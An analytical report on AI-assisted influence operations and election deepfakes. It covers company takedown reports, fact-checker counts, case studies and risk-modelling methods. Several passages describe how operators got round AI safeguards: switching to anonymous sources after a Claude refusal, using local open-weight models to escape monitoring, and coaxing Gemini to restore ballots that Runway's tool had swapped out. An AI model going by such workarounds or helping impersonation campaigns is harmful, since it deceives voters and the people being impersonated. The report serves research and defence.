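Anthropic's findings on reach largely match OpenAI's. Most of the content drew little or no real engagement, and state broadcasters provided the widest audiences. The only Category Four rating is due to the radio station in the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Claude helped a Russian coordinator fill its schedule, but the station already had its transmitter and listeners. Anthropic also linked this coordinator to Politology, so one old network may account for the highest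 rating in each company's reports.

OpenAI describes easier production workflows, while Anthropic repeatedly describes one person doing the work of a team. Anthropic's strongest case is the Bangladeshi operator, who rotated through 29 accounts and used a program that requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 picture descriptions at a time. A second program queued finished videos on YouTube a month ahead. One person could hardly have written 300 detailed stories and run the rest of the operation at that pace without AI, which supports the claim that AI lets weaker actors run larger operations.

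Anthropic gives no figure for what any operator produced before using Claude. People would probably also never have done some of the work that AI did. If rewriting a news story took a person half an hour, the French agency's 8,913 articles would have needed about 4,450 hours, or $67,000 at $15 an hour. The agency would probably not have spent that on articles that almost nobody read. Without AI, it might have copied articles, as DC Weekly did, or offered its clients fewer sites.

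Some of the services clients bought were already cheap. A user of the Turkish firm's platform requested a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account, which would cost about €64 at the NATO centre's 2025 price.

#### How steady the ratings are

Anthropic's descriptions don't always match its ratings. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three but found no evidence that the content had reached an audience beyond the channels and accounts that carried it. That fits Category Two under Nimmo's definitions, the rating Anthropic gave the French agency's network. A difference of one step in the lower half of the scale therefore means little. Ratings of Four and above rest on firmer evidence, such as a radio schedule, a published article or an official denial.

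The operation directed from the United Arab Emirates shows another difficulty. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes ghost-written testimony delivered at a session of the UN Human Rights Council, but in the case itself it could not confirm that any testimony had reached its intended audience. It chose Category Three because a higher category would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy. If the testimony did reach the council, it may have influenced a few diplomats without attracting public attention.

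### Operations that don't seek a crowd

In spring 2025, Anthropic raised this problem in its first report on influence operations. The report described a commercial service that used fake personas to promote its clients' politics. The personas built relationships with people rather than trying to go viral. Anthropic called for new ways to rate such operations alongside the Breakout Scale.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, responds to that call. It accepts that the scale suits operations that need wide exposure, but argues that it fails for those that don't and that AI will widen the gap. Its proposed replacement would also consider conversations between individuals and AI, how well fake accounts have become part of a community, and information inherent to the models themselves.

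The Iranian opposition case fits the first two additions. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. They also built profiles of dozens of people in Iran from some 52,000 messages. Anthropic gave the operation a rating of Two because the material stayed in the group's own media, but the number of platforms reached hardly matters to someone in Iran who confided in a false friend. The third addition presumably covers cases like the Pravda network.

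The new framework should describe such operations better, but it will be harder to apply. Outsiders can check whether a newspaper ran a story, but they can't see private chats, and the companies that can see parts of those chats seldom publish them. The paper also aims to assess how much AI adds. Even with a broader account of impact, a rater would need to know how well a human impersonator would have done with the same contacts, since impersonators fooled people long before AI.

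### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Other companies' reports from 2024 and early 2025 broadly support OpenAI's findings. Meta concluded after the 2024 elections that generative AI had given covert operations on its platforms only incremental gains in productivity and content. This evidence is useful because Meta observes the accounts, whereas OpenAI observes the prompts. Google, which sees prompts to its own model, Gemini, reported in January 2025 that influence operators used it for research, translation, drafting and inventing personas. It found that AI made them more productive but did not give them new capabilities.

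Microsoft's analysts noticed in April 2024 that fake audio tended to do better than fake video, and that impersonations of lesser-known people worked better than those of world leaders. Dark Clark's recordings from Ecuador and Bolivia fit that description well. None of these findings covers 2026 models, and Anthropic's cases suggest that operators have since moved from asking models for single texts to having them run much of the routine work.

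### What the companies leave out

Companies choose which of the operations they catch to report. Anthropic states that its nine cases are the most notable and novel, not typical ones, so they can't show how common any practice is. This selection makes the low average rating more telling, because even the most striking cases mostly reached small audiences. But the sample would miss an operation that persuades people without attracting attention.

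Both companies also have a commercial interest in how readers see these operations. OpenAI needs public support for data centres, and it published a report on Chinese propaganda against them. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, described OpenAI as "not a neutral party" on this issue, but noted that OpenAI did not attribute American opposition to foreign propaganda. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its report, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it blocked AI misuse for bioweapons research, Russia-Iran propaganda* (2026). A company benefits when its models look powerful and its investigators vigilant, but also when the harm looks small. Outsiders can check press stories and website addresses, but they can't check claims about prompts unless someone else has investigated the same people. All Eyes on Wagner did so in the Central African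 case and independently confirmed who was involved.

#### Whether early removal explains small audiences

Low engagement might reflect quick removal rather than weak propaganda. Anthropic argues that it stopped several operations, including the French agency's, before they could build an audience. But the agency's fake accounts dated mostly from June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards. The network therefore had at least four months to find readers for its almost 9,000 articles.

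A ban by an AI company also doesn't delete what an operator has already published, which only platforms and web hosts can do. Early removal is a better explanation for a small audience when platforms act on the same leads, as X did when it took down most of the Overload posts that ISD sampled in the spring of 2025. Companies could test this by following an operation's remaining accounts and websites for some months after a ban. If the operators carried on with another model and still found no audience, the ban was not the reason the audience was small.

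#### Models that no company watches

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, which leaves no prompts for a company to find. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had tried to plan "cyber special operations" with ChatGPT, and that the strategy behind them emphasised running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. A few months later, it noted the irony that the campaigns against American data centres had used American AI. The operators who appear in takedown reports may therefore be the ones who valued convenience over secrecy.

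Local models would also let operators avoid refusals. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, and Claude refused to help the Russian coordinator in Bangui name real people as militants. These refusals blocked the worst requests, but the coordinator switched to anonymous sources and continued. Companies' refusal counts don't show how many people then took their requests to a model that would comply.

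Platforms and outside researchers can still find posts from an operation that runs on local models, but they have to infer the use of AI from the posts, as researchers did when they found stray prompts in DC Weekly's articles.

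## How much AI-made deception appeared in elections

Takedown reports cover only the operations that a company caught and chose to describe. Fact-checkers and researchers who follow elections examine false material in circulation, regardless of who made it, so their counts give a better idea of how common AI fakes are.

People who cite these counts often confuse the number of AI fakes with their share of all deceptive material or their effect on votes. A hundred fakes could be 1 per cent of the total or half of it, and in either case they might have persuaded nobody. In the formula from the first section, a count of fakes gives only the number of items made, not their reach or persuasiveness.

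### Counts from 2024

More than 60 countries voted in 2024, by the Munich Security Conference's count, and many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the campaigns. In the United States, 16 states passed laws on AI in elections, according to PolitiFact.

Four counts from 2024 still appear in most discussions of the subject. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, published one for Meta's platforms in December. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, kept a database of false claims about the presidential race. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined a collection compiled by WIRED magazine. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, looked for viral cases in European elections.

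| Count | What the researchers started from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Everything fact-checkers rated as misinformation on its platforms during the year's major elections | AI content about politics and social topics was under 1% |
| News Literacy Project | About 1,000 false or misleading items about the US presidential race | About 6% involved generative AI |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | 78 deepfakes from elections around the world | 39 had no deceptive intent |
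| Alan Turing Institute | AI fakes that went viral around the British, EU and French elections | 16 in Britain, 11 in the EU and French elections together |

Only Meta and the News Literacy Project give a share, and their denominators differ. Meta counted AI content about politics and social topics but, as Clegg worded it, divided by all fact-checked misinformation, which would include false health cures and celebrity hoaxes. If politics made up half of the total, AI's share of political misinformation could have been nearly 2 per cent. That is still small, but people often misquote Meta's figure as a share of election misinformation. The News Literacy Project's figure is closer to such a share, though it covers only one race in one country. Its researchers also found cheapfakes about seven times as often as AI-made material.

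Kapoor and Narayanan had no total to compare their 78 deepfakes with, so they looked at the purpose of each one. Some were not meant to deceive. Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals, for example, and a candidate with laryngitis had openly used a clone of his own voice. For the 39 that were meant to deceive, they estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, and concluded that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have done the work for a few hundred dollars at most. This is a direct estimate of uplift, and a low one, but it covers money rather than time. Even a few hundred dollars is a real obstacle to a teenager, though not to a government, and hiring a voice actor also means telling someone about the plan.

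The Turing Institute's numbers are small, but they also lack a denominator. VICE reported them as showing that AI had made little difference in the American and British elections, although the research it cited was about Europe. In a separate report on the United States that November, the institute found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result, but said there was too little data on how voters behave to settle the question. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, leave the question open for the same reason.

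In August 2024, Microsoft's analysts reported that nearly all the foreign groups they tracked had tried AI, but many had gone back to simple edits, misdescribed material and putting trusted logos on false information, according to the Atlantic Council (2024). Their return to simpler methods after trying AI is good evidence that it offered them little advantage at the time.

### Miscaptioned pictures

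The largest study of how people make visual misinformation, *AMMeBa* (2024), covers all subjects, not only elections. Nicholas Dufour, Arkanath Pathak and colleagues, most of them at Google, drew on 135,838 fact-checks and had human raters record what was wrong with the pictures. The researchers distinguished changes to a picture's content, such as editing or generating it, from changes to its context, such as miscaptioning it.

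Context manipulation was historically the most common method, and simple methods still made up the majority when data collection ended in November 2023. AI-generated images were very rare until the spring of that year, then increased quickly. The press had covered AI fakes heavily well before they became common in the fact-checks.

Miscaptioning is the most common method because genuine photographs of fires, crowds, queues and damaged buildings are practically unlimited, and adding a false caption to one takes seconds. Generating a picture means writing a prompt, checking the result and possibly trying again.

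However, AMMeBa's data end just as the rise was beginning, so the study is good evidence of what people did before generative AI was easy to use but weak evidence of what they do now.

### What samples of fact-checks miss

Fact-checkers pick claims that are spreading, that they can check, and that are in a language they work in, so the claims they check aren't a random sample of what people see. They miss most private messages, much local material, and stories that mislead without containing a false statement. The vaccine headlines that Allen, Watts and Rand studied show how much harm can come from material outside the sample.

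These four counts of fact-checks also did not include views, so a photograph with 20 million views would count the same as one with 2,000.

The share of AI material in such a sample depends on three things: its true share of deceptive items, *s*; the fraction of AI items that fact-checkers recognise as AI, *r*; and how many times as likely they are to check an AI item as any other, *k*. The share they report is then:

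**reported share = (r × k × s) / (k × s + 1 − s)**

If fact-checkers are no more drawn to AI items than to others (*k* = 1), this reduces to *r × s*. If they recognise half of all AI items, a reported 6 per cent means a true share of 12 per cent. If the true share were half, they would have had to miss 88 per cent of the AI items, which is hard to believe of the pictures and videos of 2024. The reported share could also be too high, because deepfakes were news that year and fact-checkers may have been more likely to check AI items. If they recognised every AI item but were twice as likely to check one as any other item, the true share was only about 3 per cent.

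A false article written by a model looks like any other false article, and fact-checkers have no reason to check how it was written, so *r* for text is probably close to zero. The published shares therefore mostly cover AI pictures, audio and video, and the AI share of all deceptive content, including comments and articles, was almost certainly higher. Studies such as the one of DC Weekly suggest that operators found AI most useful for text.

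### Three cases cited as proof

#### Slovakia, 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. The clip came out during the legally required silence before the vote, when Slovak media and politicians may not campaign, which made it harder to answer. Šimečka's party won about 18 per cent of the vote and lost to former prime minister Robert Fico's party, Smer, which won about 23 per cent.

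Smer had led most polls for months before the election, but many articles afterwards called it the first election swung by a deepfake. The result looked like a sudden reversal because exit polls on the night had wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead.

About 3 million people voted, and the gap was 5 points, or about 150,000 votes. To create the whole gap by moving people directly from one party to the other, the clip would have had to switch about 75,000 voters. Even if it switched 5% of its listeners, far more than campaign advertising does, 1.5 million people, or half of all voters, would have had to hear it. The clip may well have moved fewer votes, but nobody measured its effect.

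In *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024) object to the attention the clip received, pointing to low trust in institutions, a public already receptive to pro-Russian stories, and politicians who spread such stories themselves. Voters who already suspected the election would be rigged didn't need a good fake to persuade them. A skilled mimic could also have faked the conversation, but imitating both the journalist and the politician would have taken more work, and AI made it possible to do this in the last days of a campaign.

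#### New Hampshire, 2024

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for the general election. The audio cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted to commissioning it and said he had wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI.

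The state's attorney general estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 calls went out. Biden was not on the ballot because his party had not sanctioned the contest, but he won with about 64 per cent of the vote through write-ins. The federal communications regulator fined Kramer $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

AI's part in this case is certain, because the people who made the audio explained how they did it, but the uplift is still small. In 2020 two other operatives, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, sent about 85,000 robocalls that falsely warned voters that police and debt collectors would use the records of people who voted by post. They used a recorded human voice and an invented organisation, and they reached at least three times as many phones as Kramer. AI gave Kramer an imitation of the president's voice, which an impersonator could also have supplied.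 His calls became famous because of how he had made them. He later said that about $500 had bought him millions of dollars' worth of attention, which seems right, and nearly all of it came from news coverage of the deepfake.

#### Romania, 2024

Romania's case had the largest consequences. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled in single figures, came first in the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December. Its reasons included undeclared campaign money and the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

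That phrase explains why Romania appears in lists of AI-influenced elections. But the intelligence documents that the president had declassified two days earlier mostly described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks, and influencers who took money to promote Georgescu without disclosing it. One TikTok user had paid promoters about $381,000. Romanian journalists at the site Snoop later reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns, which ended up helping Georgescu.

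Paid influencers and coordinated accounts are low-tech methods. Some of the accounts in Romania may have used a language model to write comments, but nobody has shown that it mattered, and TikTok's recommendation system, which is AI but not generative AI, may have had more effect than any generated video. Some Romanians dispute that an influence operation changed the election. If one did, the case supports the sceptics' view that distribution matters more than content, because the operators spent their money on distribution, which generative AI doesn't supply.

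### AI that nobody hid

Half of the deepfakes Kapoor and Narayanan studied were not meant to deceive, and the people Daepp and colleagues interviewed in India described the same pattern. The interviewees in India were influencers, political consultants and advertisers, while those in Taiwan were fact-checkers, journalists and officials. Daepp and colleagues sorted the uses of AI by whether the AI was obvious or hidden, and by whether the content promoted or attacked someone.

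The Indian creators mainly wanted to persuade. They often left the AI obvious on purpose, because a visible cartoon carried less legal and reputational risk than a convincing fake. NPR (2024) found similar material in that year's campaign, including AI memes that a trader in Jaipur said his friends forwarded to him. In Indonesia, the party Golkar used AI to make a video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Prabowo Subianto, Suharto's former son-in-law, won the presidency soon afterwards with Golkar's support. He had led the polls well before the vote, so the video can't explain much of his win.

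Taiwan's defenders faced hidden operations, but they worried less about deception than about operators making a favoured narrative look more common than it is. A thousand generated comments may each express a sincere-sounding opinion and contain no false claims, so a count of fakes would not include them.

Daepp and colleagues also found that the word "deepfake" had skewed what the defenders prepared for. It may have skewed research too. The 2024 counts all looked for the kind of AI use that people feared, which turned out to be a minor part of how campaigns and propagandists used AI.

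### Elections in 2025

In 2025, John Reid, a Republican running for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated a plainly labelled AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined to debate him, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). In New York, Andrew Cuomo's campaign briefly posted an AI advertisement that attacked Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes, then deleted it. Hashmi and Mamdani both won. Candidates who are behind have more reason to try something risky, so these results don't show that the videos failed or backfired.

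Ireland had a clearer attempt at deception. Days before the presidential election in October 2025, a fake bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ showed the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. Like the Biden robocall, it was aimed at turnout rather than opinion, so it could work without changing anyone's mind about the candidates. Connolly won with 63 per cent of the vote. Her lead was so large that she would have won even if the clip had fooled tens of thousands of people, so the case provides little evidence of what such a fake could do in a close race.

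### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The best data on the US midterms come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks election advertising. In May 2026 it began listing advertisements that used AI. Its researchers found them by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for deepfakes and other signs of AI in the advertisements they already tracked (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). They took the spending on each advertisement from estimates by the ad-tracking company AdImpact.

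| Count in 2026 | AI advertisements | Spending on them | From Republican sponsors | No AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | – | – |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 73% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | 90% | – |

The October figures come from Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. The last row comes from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, which summarises an article by the journalism institute Poynter. The 90 per cent figure is more likely to be the Republican share of spending, which was 83 per cent in September, than the Republican share of advertisements. For the share of advertisements to rise from 81 to 90 per cent in under three weeks, sponsors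 would have had to run about 200 new ones, all Republican.

The project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements in the 2024 cycle, so the recorded increase is more than 3,000-fold. Some of that increase is real, but probably not all of it. AI video was poor in 2024, and campaigns feared the reaction to it. A November 2025 study found them still wary of AI, but PolitiFact reported signs that this was changing, partly because the Trump administration used AI images so freely in its posts. But the project described its AI tracking as new in May 2026, so it may not have looked as hard at the 2024 cycle. An AI-made background or voiceover from 2024 would also be easy to miss.

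Spending on AI advertisements is a small share of the total. When the project first counted $19.7 million, spending on congressional and gubernatorial races had reached just under $2 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), so AI advertisements accounted for about 1 per cent. The $187 million is 1.7 per cent of the $10.8 billion that AdImpact forecast in 2025 for political advertising of all kinds over the cycle. The project says its figures are underestimates, and they surely are, because only 30 states require a disclaimer and campaigns can use AI without leaving a visible trace.

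#### Open advertising and covert deception

This spending does not measure deception, because the list includes any advertisement that AI helped to make, even if it only generated a background. The sponsors also mostly put their names on their advertisements, so these are not influence operations in the sense this report uses, though some were misleading.

Many election deepfakes were too absurd to fool anyone. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has a political interest in the subject, describes one that showed James Fishback, a Republican running for governor of Florida, hosting a party where Iranian leaders attacked a Star of David with scimitars. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign posted a video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The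 political group Citizens for Sanity paid at least $100,000 to promote a deepfake of James Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). Campaigns have made such caricatures for generations with cartoonists and lookalikes.

Advertisements that use AI to show a politician saying his own words are harder to classify. In October 2025, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee used an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaking a sentence from an interview he had given to a news outlet about the government shutdown. The quotation was real, but no footage of him saying it existed. A small label disclosed the use of AI. Attack advertisements commonly have an actor read a quotation over a grim photograph, and these are not usually considered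 fake.

AI's financial benefit to the big advertisers must also be modest. In October, sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 on airtime for each AI advertisement on the list. If making one without AI would have cost $20,000 (a plausible figure chosen for illustration), and AI made it free, the sponsor could buy 3 per cent more airtime. Speed probably matters more, since AI lets a campaign answer an attack the same afternoon. Candidates in small races gain the most, because many could not afford a film crew.

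Campaigns have also begun to use chatbots to talk with voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that a bot may give false information or make promises that the campaign never approved. Experiments suggest that AI adds most to persuasion in conversation, but that few people accept an invitation to chat. A campaign that has its supporters' phone numbers should get more replies than researchers who advertise to strangers, though supporters are the people it least needs to persuade.

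### What the tools will make

Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how easily a person could get election fakes from ordinary AI products. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that when the researchers put common falsehoods about rigged machines or mass voting by non-citizens to six chatbots as text, all six declined to endorse them, even under pressure. Their mistakes were minor. For instance, Claude rejected the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election but wrongly added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present.

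Every tool the researchers tried for pictures, video and audio, by contrast, produced convincing false material, including a person stuffing a drop box with postal ballots, an official-looking federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Some refusals were easy to get round. For example, Runway's video tool made a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary post, and Google's Gemini put the ballots back on request.

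*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that when the researchers repeated the image tests on six generators in October, they found that only one company had made real improvements. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

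Yet at the end of the same month NewsGuard reported in *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator had produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of tests. Both results may be right, because the Brennan Center asked for pictures of fraud at the polls while NewsGuard asked about named candidates, and a company can tighten its rules on one without changing its rules on the other. The generator may also have changed between the tests.

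These tests show what an unskilled person can make with AI in a minute, but they don't compare it with what the same person could make without AI. Anyone with a word processor could already forge a government memo. Scenes of ballot fraud can be staged, as in an October 2024 video that seemed to show a worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal ballots marked for Trump. US officials attributed the staged video to Russian operators. The fabricated immigration raid is the most likely example of AI adding something, though real footage of raids was plentiful in 2026 and a false caption would have worked nearly as well. Generators help the many people who have no actors, archive footage or patience.

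### No comparable share for 2026

The low shares from 2024 are two years old, and nobody appears to have published a new figure that could replace them. The closest is NewsGuard's tracker, which by 26 October 2026 had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). However, it doesn't separate the claims that relied on AI from the rest. Wesleyan's list has a total to compare against only for advertising, and it counts AI use rather than deception.

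My guess is that AI's share of fake pictures and videos is now substantially higher than 1 or 6 per cent. Generating a realistic clip now takes minutes, people can barely tell some of the results from real footage, and the same campaigns that avoided AI in 2024 later spent $187 million on it. AMMeBa found that AI pictures were already increasing quickly in 2023. Recycled footage and plain falsehoods are probably still very common, because false captions are as easy to write as before and old clips are easy to find. Repeating the News Literacy Project's count would test this guess.

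Such a count would be harder to make now, because the fraction of AI items that fact-checkers recognise (*r* in the formula above) must have fallen as the fakes improved. If a researcher reported 20 per cent in 2026, the true share might be 25 or 50 per cent.

### Whether the advertisements moved votes

In September, Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was unclear whether AI ads would bring out voters. In a post-election review in November, NPR concluded that the ads had not swayed the election.

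AI-made advertisements probably did not change election results, if only because advertisements of any kind rarely do. But election results are a poor way to detect small effects. Suppose that 30 races had heavy AI advertising and 200 had none, and that results typically differ from the final polls by about 5 points. The difference between the two groups would then have a margin of error of roughly 2 points. An effect of 3 or 4 points would probably show up, but an effect of half a point, which is enough to decide some races, would not.

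The effect of these advertisements is also hard to measure because Republicans bought most of them, so any national swing for or against the party would look like an effect of AI. Interviews with voters are of limited help, because people are poor judges of what influenced them. Greenwood reports a poll by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 95 per cent of likely voters called it unacceptable to show an opponent saying something they never said. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such advertising can backfire. But voters can disapprove of an advertisement and still be influenced by it. In Axios's *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, says that a synthetic clip can leave bad feelings about a politician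 even in viewers who know it is synthetic. The Pelosi and Buma experiments found the same.

A better test would randomly assign some districts or households to an AI advertisement and others to a conventional one with the same message and budget. Campaign consultants run trials like this on ordinary advertisements but rarely publish them. Most post-election analyses in effect compare an AI advertisement with no advertisement, so the added effect of using AI remains unknown.

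### Genuine footage that people called fake

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he worried more about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake than about people falling for AI material, which he did not expect to be the main harm. None of the counts include such dismissals, because the footage is authentic and the false claim is about how it was made.

The best-known American case dates from August 2024, when Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd that met her plane in Detroit. Thousands of people had been there, and news agencies and attendees had filmed it from many angles, so the claim was easy to disprove. It may still have convinced people who didn't check, and it took Trump no effort to make.

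In September 2025, reporters asked Trump about a video of a bag falling from a White House window. He said it was probably AI, although his press office had already treated the footage as genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. Politicians seldom talk so openly about using AI as an excuse.

A recording is easier to deny when there were no other witnesses. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that leaked audio of him accusing members of his own party of corruption was machine-generated. The news site Rest of World had specialists examine two clips. They could not tell whether the first, which was of poor quality, was authentic, but they judged that the second was. By then his denial had been circulating for more than two months.

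Politicians have long blamed damaging recordings on mimics. AI has made this kind of excuse more plausible and slower to rebut, since it now takes a specialist to give an opinion, which most people can't check. Many voters will ask a chatbot instead. When Brennan Center researchers showed chatbots fakes that the researchers had made, most of the chatbots failed to identify them, sometimes even when the same chatbot had generated the image. A California law that took effect in the summer of 2026 requires companies to put digital labels in AI images, but most chatbots don't look for the labels, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). A voter who asks a chatbot whether a damaging clip is real can therefore get a confident answer in seconds that may well be wrong.

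## How threat models should use the low-tech baseline

People who decide whether to release a model, or how to protect an election, have to act on this incomplete evidence. Many of them work from a threat model, a structured account of who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and what limits them at each step. Most steps of an influence operation are older than AI, so a threat model without a low-tech baseline will wrongly attribute harm to AI when the same people could have done it anyway.

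### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a method for building the baseline in. They wrote it for AI models that anyone can download, and took the general approach from computer security. They define marginal risk as the risk that such models add beyond closed models or older tools such as web search. This is close to uplift, but it also takes account of how well society can defend itself. Applied to influence operations, their six steps are:

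1. Name the threat, including the actor, the actor's resources and the way the harm would happen. "Disinformation" is too vague, but "a state agency plants forged documents in the Peruvian press" is specific enough for others to check.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning what the same actor can do without AI. The agency could hire a forger and a Spanish speaker.
3. Describe the existing defences. Platforms delete fake accounts, editors phone the ministry, and many readers distrust unfamiliar sources.
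4. Look for evidence of added risk. AI may only duplicate what the actor could already do, or it may get past a defence. AI-written articles get past plagiarism checks, for example, but a phone call to the ministry exposes a forged letter whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, perhaps with AI tools of their own.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

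According to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the method covers the whole path to harm, not only AI's part in it, and so reveals more possible defences.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The one on disinformation, by Micah Musser, left out existing defences and evidence of added risk. An incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models add risk.

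They also tried the method on two threats. They judged the added risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders have better access to their own systems. They judged it considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent. Photoshop could already produce such images, but a model tuned to one person's face lets people without editing skills make them, and the defences are weak. Defences may also be weak against a fake recording of a little-known council candidate, since few voters know the voice and there may be no newsroom to check it.

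The method does not weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover risks that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Other researchers have put numbers on the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes first estimating every quantity in a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and past cases, and then estimating what the models add. Before sending twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert for review, the researchers altered three of them, along with the reasons given for those three, a check that can show whether a reviewer is judging the numbers or just approving them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to cyberattacks, with separate scenarios for attackers of different ability.

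Base rates are less well known for influence operations than for cyberattacks. OpenAI's set of 30 operations is one of the larger samples with consistent ratings, and it includes only operations that somebody caught.

### A baseline that moves

The result also depends on what the modeller compares AI with. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organisations have used earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models as baselines. The paper warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs unnoticed because each comparison starts from a higher level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same objection to comparing a new model only with existing ones, especially when developers publish models they can't withdraw.

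Suppose each new model raises the risk by 10 per cent over the previous one. No single release looks alarming, but after seven releases the risk has nearly doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95).

A baseline without generative AI avoids this. It still needs updating, because non-AI methods and their prices change too, including the price of fake comments. Comparing a model with its rivals shows only whether withholding that model would make any difference. If a freely available model can already write the same posts, withholding another does little, even if the two together have added a lot since 2021. A threat model should report both comparisons.

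### Persuasion in safety frameworks

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the main dangers to test for before releasing a model until April 2025, when the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* dropped the category. Since then, the company has tracked a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with tools available in about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts a harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

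OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new Californian and EU requirements, brought the subject back by listing harmful manipulation as one of four risk areas. It names influence operations and election interference. The EU requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory.

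| Document | Treatment of persuasion | Comparison with non-AI methods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Not tracked | Required for any risk that OpenAI tracks, against tools of about 2021 |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | A risk area with no levels defined | None for manipulation, though the biology levels have one |
| Google DeepMind's framework, April 2026 | An exploratory threshold | Yes, "relative to a baseline without generative AI" |
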